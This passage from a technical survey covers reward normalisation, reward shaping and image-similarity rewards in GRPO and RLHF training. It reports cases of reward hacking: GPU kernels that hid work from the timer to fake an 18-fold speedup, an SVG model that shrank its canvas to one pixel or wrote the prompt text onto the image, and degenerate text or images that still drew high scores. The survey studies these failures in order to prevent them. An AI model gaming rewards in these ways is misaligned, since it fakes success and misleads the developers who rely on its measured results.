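*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.001 or by 1. The paper also studies a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, where the policy should settle on a mix of two answers. Division shifted the predicted mix by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the shifted prediction. The paper therefore uses advantages without division.

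### Whether to drop the division

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias". Other reinforcement-learning methods often divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch, which leaves the relative weights of the questions unchanged. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes the division by each question's standard deviation so that training maximises the average reward.

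This bias matters more when the model can't learn to solve every question. The average of $p$ and the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ both reach their maximum when the model solves every question, so if it can get there, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the order and speed of learning. If the model has to get worse at some questions to improve on others, or if training stops early, the two objectives can favour different policies.

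Liu and colleagues' experiment can't settle the matter, because Dr. GRPO also removes a second term, which divides each answer's loss by its length and so penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both terms removed, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy stayed about the same. The shorter answers probably come from removing the length term.

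The best evidence for dividing by $\sigma$ comes from Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They argue that it gives each question a suitable step size. A gradient step is safe only if the gradient changes little along the way. For a pass-or-fail reward, they prove that the gradient's rate of change is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$. Questions that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore allow larger steps, and dividing by $\sigma$ makes the steps on those questions larger.

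Under their assumptions, this improves the guaranteed speed of learning whenever the average standard deviation within a question is below 0.4. This condition is easy to meet with pass-or-fail rewards, whose standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. But the proof assumes exact gradients, error-free rewards and questions that don't interfere with one another. In their training runs, the gradients of different questions were nearly independent at first but less so later.

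Ge and colleagues also tested division by the standard deviation separately, with the baseline and optimiser unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easy and hard problems from GSM8K. All the methods performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, GRPO, which divides within each question, was more accurate on the training problems than the version without division, by about 3 points on the easy problems and 7 points on the hard ones. The gap then narrowed. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also did worse than dividing within each question.

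The methods ranked in the same order on held-out competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, but this was a single run. When the model could already solve most of its training problems, there was no clear difference between the methods across three runs. Ge and colleagues say this is because few problems still produced a gradient, and those that did were of similar difficulty.

All these experiments used pass-or-fail rewards, where division can't greatly amplify a small difference. They support keeping the division when the verifier is reliable and the problems vary in difficulty, but they provide little evidence about noisy graded rewards.

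### Clustered scores in image generation

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used graded rewards to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with groups of eight images. When the reward came from HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160 as the colours became oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, another image-scoring model, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were closer together within groups than UnifiedReward's, and reward hacking began earlier with HPSv2.

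Wang and colleagues blame an "illusory advantage", in which dividing by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, turns trivial differences in score into large advantages. They argue that the size of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma$. This is true if the differences between scores stay fixed, but when scores cluster, those differences shrink along with $\sigma$. A group with clustered scores therefore gets an update of ordinary size, when it should get a much smaller one. The comparison between HPSv2 and UnifiedReward is only suggestive, because the two models differ in their biases as well as in the spread of their scores.

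Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues also tried computing win rates from UnifiedReward's own scores, which keeps the order of the images but discards how far apart their scores are. The table shows the results on UniGenBench, their test of how well images match their prompts.

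| Training reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 |

Most of the improvement over UnifiedReward's scores came from switching to direct comparisons. But using win rates computed from the same scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, so part of the problem was how training used the scores.

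Wang and colleagues say that win rates help partly because they are more spread out than raw scores, but GRPO divides by that spread. If there are no ties, the best of eight images gets an advantage of +1.53 even if all eight are nearly identical, so win rates don't remove the illusory advantage. They do limit the effect of outliers, since an image that scores far above seven similar ones gets an advantage of up to +2.65 from raw scores but only +1.53 from win rates. This limit may explain the benefit better than the wider spread does, if the images that exploited UnifiedReward often received unusually high scores.

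Randomly reversing 10% of the direct comparisons also did little harm, lowering the score from 69.46 to 67.92. But the comparisons take longer, because a group of eight needs 28 of them instead of eight scores. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, this raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

### How one outlier hides the other differences

Suppose a model makes eight estimates of a distance, and the reward is minus the squared error. Seven estimates are off by 0.1 to 0.7 metres, and the eighth is off by 10 metres. The eighth earns −100, which raises the standard deviation of the rewards to 33. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the eighth estimate has an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven have advantages between +0.37 and +0.38. The update therefore reinforces the estimate that is off by 0.7 metres almost as strongly as the one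 that is off by 0.1 metres.

Jiao and colleagues' smooth reward avoids this by turning squared errors into scores between 0 and 1. With $k=1$, the estimate that is off by 10 metres gets a reward of almost 0 instead of −100. The best estimate then has an advantage of +0.67 and the seventh-best has −0.09, so the gap between them grows from about 0.01 to 0.77.

Extreme rewards can be limited without losing the spread that speeds up learning. A well-placed limit mainly affects rare extremes and leaves the ordinary differences between rewards large enough to learn from. Multiplying every reward by 0.001, by contrast, shrinks all the differences, including those between outputs that the policy usually produces.

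### A sigmoid around a reference answer

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, apply this idea to learned reward models. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the score $r$ of each response with the scores of $M$ reference responses from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}}^m)}}.$$

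Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, and each term is then the model's predicted probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. The reward can't exceed 1, and it changes fastest when the two responses have similar scores, as they usually do at the start of training. With one reference, raising a response's score from 0.5 below the reference to 0.5 above it adds 0.245 to the reward, while raising it from 5 above to 6 above adds only 0.004.

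If the first responses already scored around 4, then without a reference score to subtract, they would fall on the flat part of the curve, where one more point adds only about 0.01. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, versions without the subtraction did worse, but a single reference response worked about as well as ten.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and used another language model to judge its responses against those of the starting model. Reward hacking began when the average score reached about 6. The policy trained on the original scores passed that level and its responses became nonsense, while the average score with PAR stayed below 6. The best checkpoint in the table is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

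| Reward used in training | Win rate, best checkpoint | Win rate after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation from its running mean | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% |

PAR made the timing of stopping training less critical, though it didn't produce a better model than stopping at the right moment. Unlike min-max rescaling, it also kept a high win rate for a second epoch.

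Clipping a reward means replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. The clipping here probably failed because the range followed the running mean, so its limits rose as the policy's scores increased. A fixed ceiling of 5 reduced reward hacking.

Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced hacking, which suggests that some of PAR's benefit comes from scale. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so PAR makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to differences in the original score. Min-max rescaling, which shrinks the rewards linearly, also prevented a collapse in the first epoch. PAR's better result in the second epoch suggests that the sigmoid's shape helps as well.

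PAR also reduced variance. The loss of PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future rewards, was smaller and steadier with PAR than with the original scores. Fu and colleagues prove that limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 keeps the variance of the discounted total reward below $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. But their experiments used $\gamma = 1$, which makes this bound infinite. The variance of a single reward between 0 and 1 still can't exceed 0.25.

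They also prove that the sigmoid gives the gradient with the least variance among rewards with the same average as a random yes-or-no preference, so using the probability of a "yes" as the reward is less noisy than drawing a random answer with that probability. The proof doesn't show that the sigmoid has lower variance than other bounded functions.

GRPO partly undoes this kind of shaping. If every response in a group scores far above the reference, the PAR rewards are nearly equal, which should make the update small, but dividing by the standard deviation restores it to full size. Fu and colleagues saw only a slight benefit from PAR with GRPO, but they also saw no reward hacking, which they attribute to the absence of a critic. That can't be a general protection, since Wang and colleagues' image models also had no critic and still hacked their rewards.

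### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty may not protect against extreme errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the sum of the true value and an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true value is not heavy-tailed, the gain comes from the error, and the true value ends up no higher than at the start.

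The table shows two ways to raise the average reward by about 10. The starting probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Reward of the extreme outputs | New probability of producing them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

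With a heavy tail, the policy can make the divergence arbitrarily small by shifting probability to rarer and more extreme outputs. With a light tail, these outputs start out so improbable that the divergence stays large. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value is unbounded. They doubt that the two are independent in practice.

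The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. The output in the second row has a starting probability of one in a trillion, so a policy gradient method would almost never sample it.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also appeared light-tailed. They searched for text that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from an ordinary chat model, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

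Limiting each output's reward rules out this failure, because a rare output can then raise the average only slightly. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the *average* reward can make matters worse, because once the average is near its limit, the policy gains more by reducing its KL divergence than by producing better outputs. Even with a limit on each output's reward, a policy can exploit an ordinary error that gives a bad output a higher score than a good one.

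### Clipping noisy speed measurements

Li, Wang and colleagues (*CUDA-L1*, 2025) had to deal with noisy and extreme rewards when they trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The reward was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one, but repeated timings of the same program varied considerably.

They reduced the noise mainly by measuring more carefully. Each program ran for 30 minutes on its own GPU, alternating with the reference program in random order. They divided the measurements into seven sets and discarded the result if the sets' averages differed too much. Otherwise, they used the median of the seven averages. They then rounded the speedup towards 1, so 1.118 became 1.11. If a speedup was above 3 or more than twice the previous record, they repeated the test on another GPU and accepted the result only if the two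 measurements were within 10% of each other.

Li and colleagues also standardised the rewards and clipped them at ±1.5 so that one very fast program would not dominate an update. They chose 1.5 because they considered a 1.5-fold speedup a significant improvement, but after standardisation the limit is 1.5 standard deviations, which could correspond to a much larger or smaller speedup.

GRPO's own normalisation can also cancel the effect of clipping. Suppose seven programs run at the reference speed and the eighth is 20 times as fast. If GRPO normalises the group after clipping, as Li and colleagues' description suggests, the eighth program's advantage is +2.65 with or without clipping. Clipping the advantages after normalisation would avoid this. Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods doesn't include a version without clipping, so the effect of clipping is unknown.

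Their most serious problem was a timing flaw that clipping didn't solve. In early training, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to parallel GPU queues that the timer did not monitor, which produced an overall reported speedup of 18 times without making the programs faster. A clipped reward would still have ranked these programs above correctly timed ones, so Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue to finish.

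## Pixel-aligned and perceptual metrics as rewards

Some models take a target image, such as an icon, a chart or a geometric diagram, and write code to reproduce it. The code is often SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that lists shapes with their positions and colours. A renderer turns the code into a picture, and the reward measures how closely that picture matches the target.

Comparing images catches errors that are hard to see in the code. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to turn charts into plotting code, gives the example of a chart with overlapping text. The chart still gets full marks from rules that compare its type, layout, text and colours with the target's. But methods of comparing images differ in the size of their rewards and in which mistakes affect the score.

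### Six image metrics

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the two images' values at each of $N$ pixels:

$$\text{MSE}(x, \hat x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - \hat x_i)^2.$$

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in both images. If a window has mean brightness $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$ in one image, $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y^2$ in the other, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ between them, its score is

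$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows.

Perceptual metrics pass two images through a neural network and compare the features it computes. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) takes features from several layers of an image-recognition network and averages their squared differences at matching positions, with weights fitted to human judgments. A lower LPIPS means the images are more similar.

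To compare two images, DINO and CLIP similarity usually reduce each one to a single vector $f(x)$ and take the cosine of the angle between the vectors. DINO networks learn from images alone, while CLIP learns to match images with captions. DreamSim combines features from DINO and two versions of CLIP. Its developers tuned it on about 20,000 sets of three images, for which people had chosen the more similar pair (*Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, 2024).

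| Metric | What it compares | Changes that may hardly affect it |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | Colours at each pixel | How far a thin object is from its correct place |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | How far an object has moved, once it is outside the window |
| LPIPS | Network features at matching positions | Fine texture and some very small shifts |
| DreamSim | Overall features, tuned to human judgments | Small errors in position |
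| DINO | Overall features learned from images | Small shifts, and wrong letters or numbers |
| CLIP | Overall features learned from images and captions | Fine detail and exact layout |

These metrics also differ in how widely their scores vary. *VCode* (2025) scored SVG pictures from 12 models with DINOv2 and with SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP. The models' average scores ranged from 14.3 to 33.0 with DINOv2 but only from 58.6 to 72.3 with SigLIP 2. These differences between models are only weak evidence of how much the scores would vary between one policy's attempts at the same picture.

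### A line in the wrong place

Suppose the target is a black vertical line, one pixel wide, on a white image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the model draws the line one pixel too far to the right, 224 pixels are white that should be black and 224 are black that should be white, which together make up 0.9% of the image. If the line is 50 pixels too far to the right, the same number of pixels are wrong.

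Squared error therefore gives every misplaced line the same score, however close it is to the target. If a policy places the line at random within 10 pixels of its target, only one attempt in 21 is exactly right. The reward is then pass-or-fail, and about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no exact match and so produce no update. Leaving the line out makes only 0.45% of the pixels wrong, half as many as misplacing it does, so a blank page also scores better than a line that is one pixel off.

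Blurring both images helps. With a Gaussian blur of standard deviation $s$ pixels, the squared error for a line displaced by $d$ pixels is proportional to $1 - e^{-d^2/4s^2}$. The table gives the error as a percentage of its maximum for each amount of blur.

| Displacement | No blur | $s = 3$ | $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 100% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 3 pixels | 100% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 10 pixels | 100% | 94% | 22% |
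| 20 pixels | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 50 pixels | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

With more blur, the score improves as the line moves closer from further away, but it barely differs between a perfect line and one that is a pixel off. A developer could start with a wide blur and narrow it during training, much as Jiao and colleagues tightened their reward for distance estimates. Blurring also makes the line fainter. With $s = 3$, the maximum squared error is about a tenth of its value without blur, so the reward variance falls unless the developer rescales the scores.

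Thin lines are the worst case for squared error. By contrast, if the target is a filled square 50 pixels wide, the score improves steadily as the drawn square approaches it, as long as the two overlap. A shift of one pixel makes 0.2% of the image wrong, a shift of 10 pixels 2%, and a shift of 50 pixels 10%.

Perceptual metrics can have the opposite problem and miss small differences that matter. The networks in DreamSim divide an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a line that moves by one pixel usually stays in the same column of patches, so its features may barely change. This is desirable for an icon, where nobody would notice the shift. But on a chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 over 200 pixels, a bar that is 10 pixels too tall overstates its value by 5.

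A metric's sensitivity to small shifts also depends on the network it uses. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) measured how much shifting images by a pixel or two reduced each metric's agreement with people about whether two images looked the same. A two-pixel shift lowered agreement by about 18 percentage points for MS-SSIM, which applies SSIM at several scales, and by 7 and 3 points for two versions of LPIPS. But *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) shows a case where a one-pixel shift, which people don't notice, changes which of two images LPIPS rates as closer to a third.

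### When the background earns most of the reward

Diagrams consist mostly of thin lines on an empty background. In *Hierarchical Process Reward Models are Symbolic Vision Learners*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to describe geometric diagrams as lists of points, lines, shapes and relations. A fixed program then redrew each diagram from its description. The reward compared each redrawing with the original, combining squared error (weighted 60%), SSIM (30%) and DINO similarity (10%).

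The reward stopped rising early in training, and the KL divergence from the starting policy stayed close to zero, so the policy had hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues call this a collapse and attribute it to the uniform backgrounds, which gave all the reconstructions nearly the same reward.

Suppose black lines cover 2% of a white page, and the reward is 1 minus the mean squared error. A blank page gets 2% of the pixels wrong and earns 0.98, and so does a drawing with half the lines in the right place and half in the wrong place. A perfect drawing earns only 0.02 more. The reward ranks the perfect drawing first, but its low variance slows learning, as in Razin and colleagues' theorem.

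The effect was stronger because this version of GRPO subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so close scores gave small advantages. The KL penalty added to the problem. With Zhang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.03, scoring 0.01 higher than another output raises an output's odds against it by a factor of only 1.4 under the optimal policy.

Zhang and colleagues prefer power normalisation as a remedy. It rescales the rewards in each group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then raises them to a power that falls from 3 to 1 during training. The table shows the effect on the rewards for four reconstructions of one diagram.

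| Original reward | Advantage, original | Advantage, rescaled | Advantage, rescaled and cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.970 | −0.004 | −0.43 | −0.28 |
| 0.972 | −0.002 | −0.23 | −0.28 |
| 0.975 | +0.001 | +0.08 | −0.16 |
| 0.980 | +0.006 | +0.58 | +0.72 |

Rescaling makes the differences 100 times larger. Cubing increases the standard deviation by only about another 10%, but it concentrates the credit on the best reconstruction, so the second best loses probability. Most of the extra variance therefore comes from the rescaling, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would have had a similar effect.

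The other remedy adds random noise to four of the eight redrawn images before scoring them, which lowers their rewards. Zhang and colleagues compare this to showing the model difficult negative examples. But if the noise lowers each image's reward by about the same amount, it adds nothing to the expected gradient, as with Wei and colleagues' reward dithering.

Both remedies nevertheless worked. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model on synthetic diagrams and on Geo170K, a set of geometry problems. Squared errors are in thousandths.

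| Training | MSE, synthetic | SSIM, synthetic | MSE, Geo170K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the image reward | 7.02 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Image reward, no remedy | 6.99 | 0.81 | 28.3 |
| Noise on half the images | 6.20 | 0.87 | 22.4 |
| Power normalisation | 6.13 | 0.89 | 21.8 |

As with dithering, the noise may have helped by moving the policy at random until it found better reconstructions.

### Which image reward works best for vector graphics

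Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, avoid the problem of the uniform background by normalising the images instead of the rewards. They shift and scale the pixel values of each image to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and then compute

$$R = \operatorname{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl\|x^{\text{norm}} - \hat x^{\text{norm}}\bigr\|^2,\; -1,\; 1\right).$$

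Before clipping, this equals $2\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two images' pixel values. In the example with lines covering 2% of the page, the half-correct drawing now gets −0.02 and the perfect one gets 1, a gap of 1.02 instead of 0.02. *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation* (Kaduri, Feingold et al., 2026) uses the same reward and assigns −1 to a blank page. But normalisation doesn't help with the single misplaced line, which gets −1 wherever the model puts it.

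Rodriguez and colleagues also tried an edge reward, which partly solves that problem. It finds the edges in both images, thickens and blurs them, then compares them pixel by pixel. The blur spreads over 13 pixels, so two edges up to about 14 pixels apart can overlap, and the score can improve.

They used several combinations of rewards to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model that had already learned to write SVG code from examples. The test set had 600 detailed images, and the table shows the best result on each metric during training.

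| Reward | MSE (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 7.48 | 17.44 | 78.40 | 92.6 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 10.90 | 88.25 | 95.85 |
| Edges, compared by pixel | 4.60 | 10.95 | 88.30 | 95.60 |
| Pixels and edges | 4.50 | 10.95 | 88.25 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 11.30 | 87.90 | 95.90 |
| DreamSim on edges | 4.85 | 11.35 | 87.90 | 96.00 |
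| Both edge rewards and code length | 4.75 | 10.80 | 88.30 | 96.00 |
| All of the above | 4.55 | 10.75 | 88.45 | 96.00 |

Training with DreamSim as the only image reward reduced squared error by 95% as much as training with the pixel reward did, even though DreamSim doesn't measure squared error. Rodriguez and colleagues nonetheless describe DreamSim alone as performing poorly. Having any image reward mattered much more than which one was used. The model trained with DreamSim scored slightly higher on DINO similarity than the one trained with the pixel reward, but this is weak evidence that its pictures look better, because DreamSim includes a DINO network.

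The training curves differ more than the final scores. DreamSim rewards stopped improving early, while adding the edge reward to the pixel reward slightly sped up the start of training. The edge reward alone ended with a lower squared error than the pixel reward, even though the pixel reward is much closer to squared error. This is consistent with blurring giving more useful guidance, but the gap is small and could be due to chance.

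*ReDiF* (2025) offers some further evidence that pixel rewards can compete with perceptual ones. It trained a fast "student" image generator to imitate a slower "teacher" by comparing images that both made from the same random noise. On small ImageNet images, only five of the 12 rewards based on perceptual features beat pixel MSE, and DINOv3 features alone did much worse than MSE. The shared noise probably helped MSE, because it gives the student and teacher images similar layouts, which makes their pixels easier to compare.

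### Exploiting the renderer and the length reward

The most direct reward hack that Rodriguez and colleagues found exploited the rendering step. They originally compared images at the resolution set by the SVG's viewbox, which defines the size of its canvas. The model learned to set the canvas to one pixel by one pixel. The system then shrank the target to match, which removed nearly all the detail and made the image reward very high. The researchers fixed this by always rendering at the target's own size.

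The second problem came from the reward for short code. If $L$ is the program's length and $L^*$ is the length of the reference program, this reward is

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\, L - L^*/2)}{L^*}\right)^2.$$

If the reference has 1,000 tokens, a program of the same length earns a length reward of 0.75, while programs of 500 and 100 tokens both earn 1. The reward therefore pushes the policy towards half the reference length and doesn't penalise it for going further. Programs became shorter until the output was unusable. Penalising very short programs was less stable than starting the length reward at a weight of 0.1 and raising it during training.

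A third hack appeared when the model drew from a written description instead of an image. The reward included CLIP similarity between the description and the picture, and the model learned to write the description on the picture. Rodriguez and colleagues removed text elements before rendering and added a vision-language model as a judge. A smoother image metric would not have fixed any of these three problems.

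### Charts, tables and a learned judge

In charts, a small visual difference can change the meaning. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) show a chart with errors in its colour bar, vertical axis and bubble positions that still has a DINO similarity above 0.99 with the target. They argue that DINO networks learn to ignore small shifts and changes of scale, which matter in a chart. CLIP-like networks may be even less suitable. *Breaking the SFT Plateau* (2025) found that models trained to match images with text judge similarity too coarsely to capture fine differences between chart elements.

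Visual-ERM, an alternative to these metrics, is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that lists the differences between the target and the rendered image and rates the severity of each. The reward falls as the total severity rises, and the model being fine-tuned gets a separate reward for code that renders. To train Visual-ERM, Liu, Ding and colleagues introduced errors into correct programs, collected others from weaker models, and had GPT-5-mini label them.

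They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B with each reward, starting from the same model for charts and for tables. The chart scores are averages over two tasks in ChartMimic, a test of chart-drawing code. In one task the model copies a chart, and in the other it draws a new chart in the same style. The table task is to turn a picture of a table into text markup. TEDS, a rule-based metric for that task, counts the edits needed to turn one table's structure and contents into another's.

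| Training reward | Charts | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| TEDS | not tested | 74.8 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 |

The DINO reward achieved more than three quarters of Visual-ERM's improvement on charts, despite missing errors like those in the flawed chart, but it made the model much worse on tables. Liu, Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to text, because DINO features contain useful information about a chart's appearance, but a table depends on exact words, numbers and layout.

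Another likely reason is that many of the original model's chart programs didn't run. The DINO reward raised the share that ran from 82.2% to 90.8% on the copying task and from 86.8% to 91.7% on the other task. If a failed program scores zero, the average score of the programs that ran rose by only about 1 point with the DINO reward and 2.4 points with Visual-ERM. The programs that newly ran may have been for harder charts, which would hide some improvement. Still, much of the gain on charts probably came from learning to write working code, which a model can learn even from a coarse image reward. Table markup is simpler and less likely to fail, so this gain was probably smaller for tables.

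The DINO reward also failed to help with SVG code when the starting model was strong. For VinciCoder-8B, it raised CLIP similarity only from 92.5 to 92.7, but lowered SSIM from 81.1 to 76.9 and worsened LPIPS from 19.2 to 23.3. Visual-ERM improved all three metrics. In Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, DreamSim improved both SSIM and LPIPS. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the metric or the starting model explains the difference in results.

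Visual-ERM itself makes many mistakes. On a test of 1,335 image pairs with errors checked by experts, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, was 42.1 out of 100. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from, scored 5.3. That low score may help explain why, in *ViCo* (2026), replacing the paper's own chart reward with Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge lowered the trained model's visual score on ChartMimic from 81.5 to 72.3. On complicated layouts with several charts, all three rewards that *ViCo* tested had correlations below 0.5 with human judgments.

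A judge may do better if it has to answer narrower questions. In *CharTide*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) wrote ten questions about each target chart, covering its titles, legends and numbers. During training, a vision-language model answers them from the redrawn chart alone, and the reward is the share it gets right. Zheng and colleagues first filtered the data to keep only charts for which this model could answer at least nine of the questions from the original image, so that most wrong answers would reflect errors in the redrawing.

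This reward can miss style faults that none of the questions cover, so they added a similarity score from WebSSL, another network that learns from images. They found that WebSSL detected drawings with broken structure better than DINO or SigLIP did. With both rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model's score for overall chart quality on ChartMimic rose from 86.4 to 91.6.

### Mixing metrics and scoring unfinished drawings

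A reward can also combine pixel-aligned and perceptual metrics. *RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao et al., 2026) weights pixel accuracy at 0.3, DINOv2 similarity at 0.5 and code length at 0.2. It includes DINOv2 because squared error is too sensitive to small shifts that don't affect how good a picture looks.

Their pixel reward is $e^{-3\,\text{MSE}}$, which changes fastest when the error is small. It doesn't solve the thin-line problem, since a misplaced line earns 0.974 no matter how far it is from the correct position, while a missing one earns 0.987. Their length reward avoids the flaw in Rodriguez and colleagues' version, because the policy gains nothing by making a program shorter than the reference. A program gets the full length reward if it is at most 1.5 times as long as the reference and nothing if it is at least three times as long.

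Reinforcement learning with this mixture reduced the squared error of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.412 to 0.072. The full method, which also shows the model a map of its errors and lets it revise the drawing once, reached 0.060. Liu, Mao and colleagues didn't train with each part of the reward separately, so it is unclear how much the mixture itself contributed.

Kaduri and colleagues kept a pixel reward but computed it many times per drawing. An SVG program draws one element after another, so the system can close an unfinished program, render it and score the partial picture. The change in score after each drawing command becomes the reward for that command. Suppose the score starts at −1 for a blank page and moves to −0.2, −0.4 and finally 0.5. The rewards for the three commands are then +0.8, −0.2 and +0.9, whereas with an ordinary reward for the finished picture, all three would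 share the same 0.5.

Each command's reward also counts toward the tokens just before it, discounted by 10% per token. This lets a later improvement make up for a command that temporarily lowers the score, such as one that draws a shape the next command will partly cover. Since these rewards don't depend on the other drawings in the group, they can produce an update even when all the finished pictures score the same.

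Kaduri and colleagues trained OmniSVG-4B with rewards for progress, for the finished picture, or for both.

| Training | MSE, illustrations | MSE, icons | Average tokens, illustrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.11 | 5.80 | 11,300 |
| Reward for the finished picture | 5.08 | 4.12 | 5,700 |
| Reward for progress | 2.27 | 2.20 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 1.23 | 2,500 |

All three rewards used the same pixel metric, so the improvement came from applying it more often. Scoring only after every few commands gave worse results. People preferred the combined method's pictures to those from the finished-picture reward in 74% of comparisons. The partial scores show which command went wrong but not how to correct it, because a thin line one pixel from its target still gets the same penalty as one 50 pixels away.

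## Learned reward models and rule-based checks

TEDS scores a table by a fixed rule, while Visual-ERM is a trained neural network. Developers have the same two options for scoring text. A rule-based check is a hand-written program, such as one that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs tests. A learned reward model is a neural network that scores outputs. It is usually trained on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one. Some verifiers fall in between because they use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the key.

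| Property | Learned reward model | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Nearly every output gets a different score | Often only two values, so many groups are uniform |
| Noise | None if the network outputs a score directly, some if it writes a judgment first | Usually none |
| Systematic error | Depends on style and wording, and changes as the policy's outputs change | Rejects unusual formats and misses whatever the rule leaves out |
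| Scale | Arbitrary, with no natural zero | Set by the developer |
| Cost | Preference data, training and a large network to run | Cheap to run, but needs answer keys or tests |

A learned reward model almost never gives two different answers the same score, so nearly every group produces an update, even if all its answers are wrong. In that case, the update depends entirely on how the reward model ranks wrong answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives small score differences as much weight as large ones.

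A network that outputs a number directly gives the same text the same score every time, so repeated grading can't average out its errors. A judge that writes out its reasoning first can reach different verdicts on the same text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way to reduce this variation. To label training pairs for a reward model, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a language model compare each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

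The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary because of how the model learns. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard training loss as

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}}.$$

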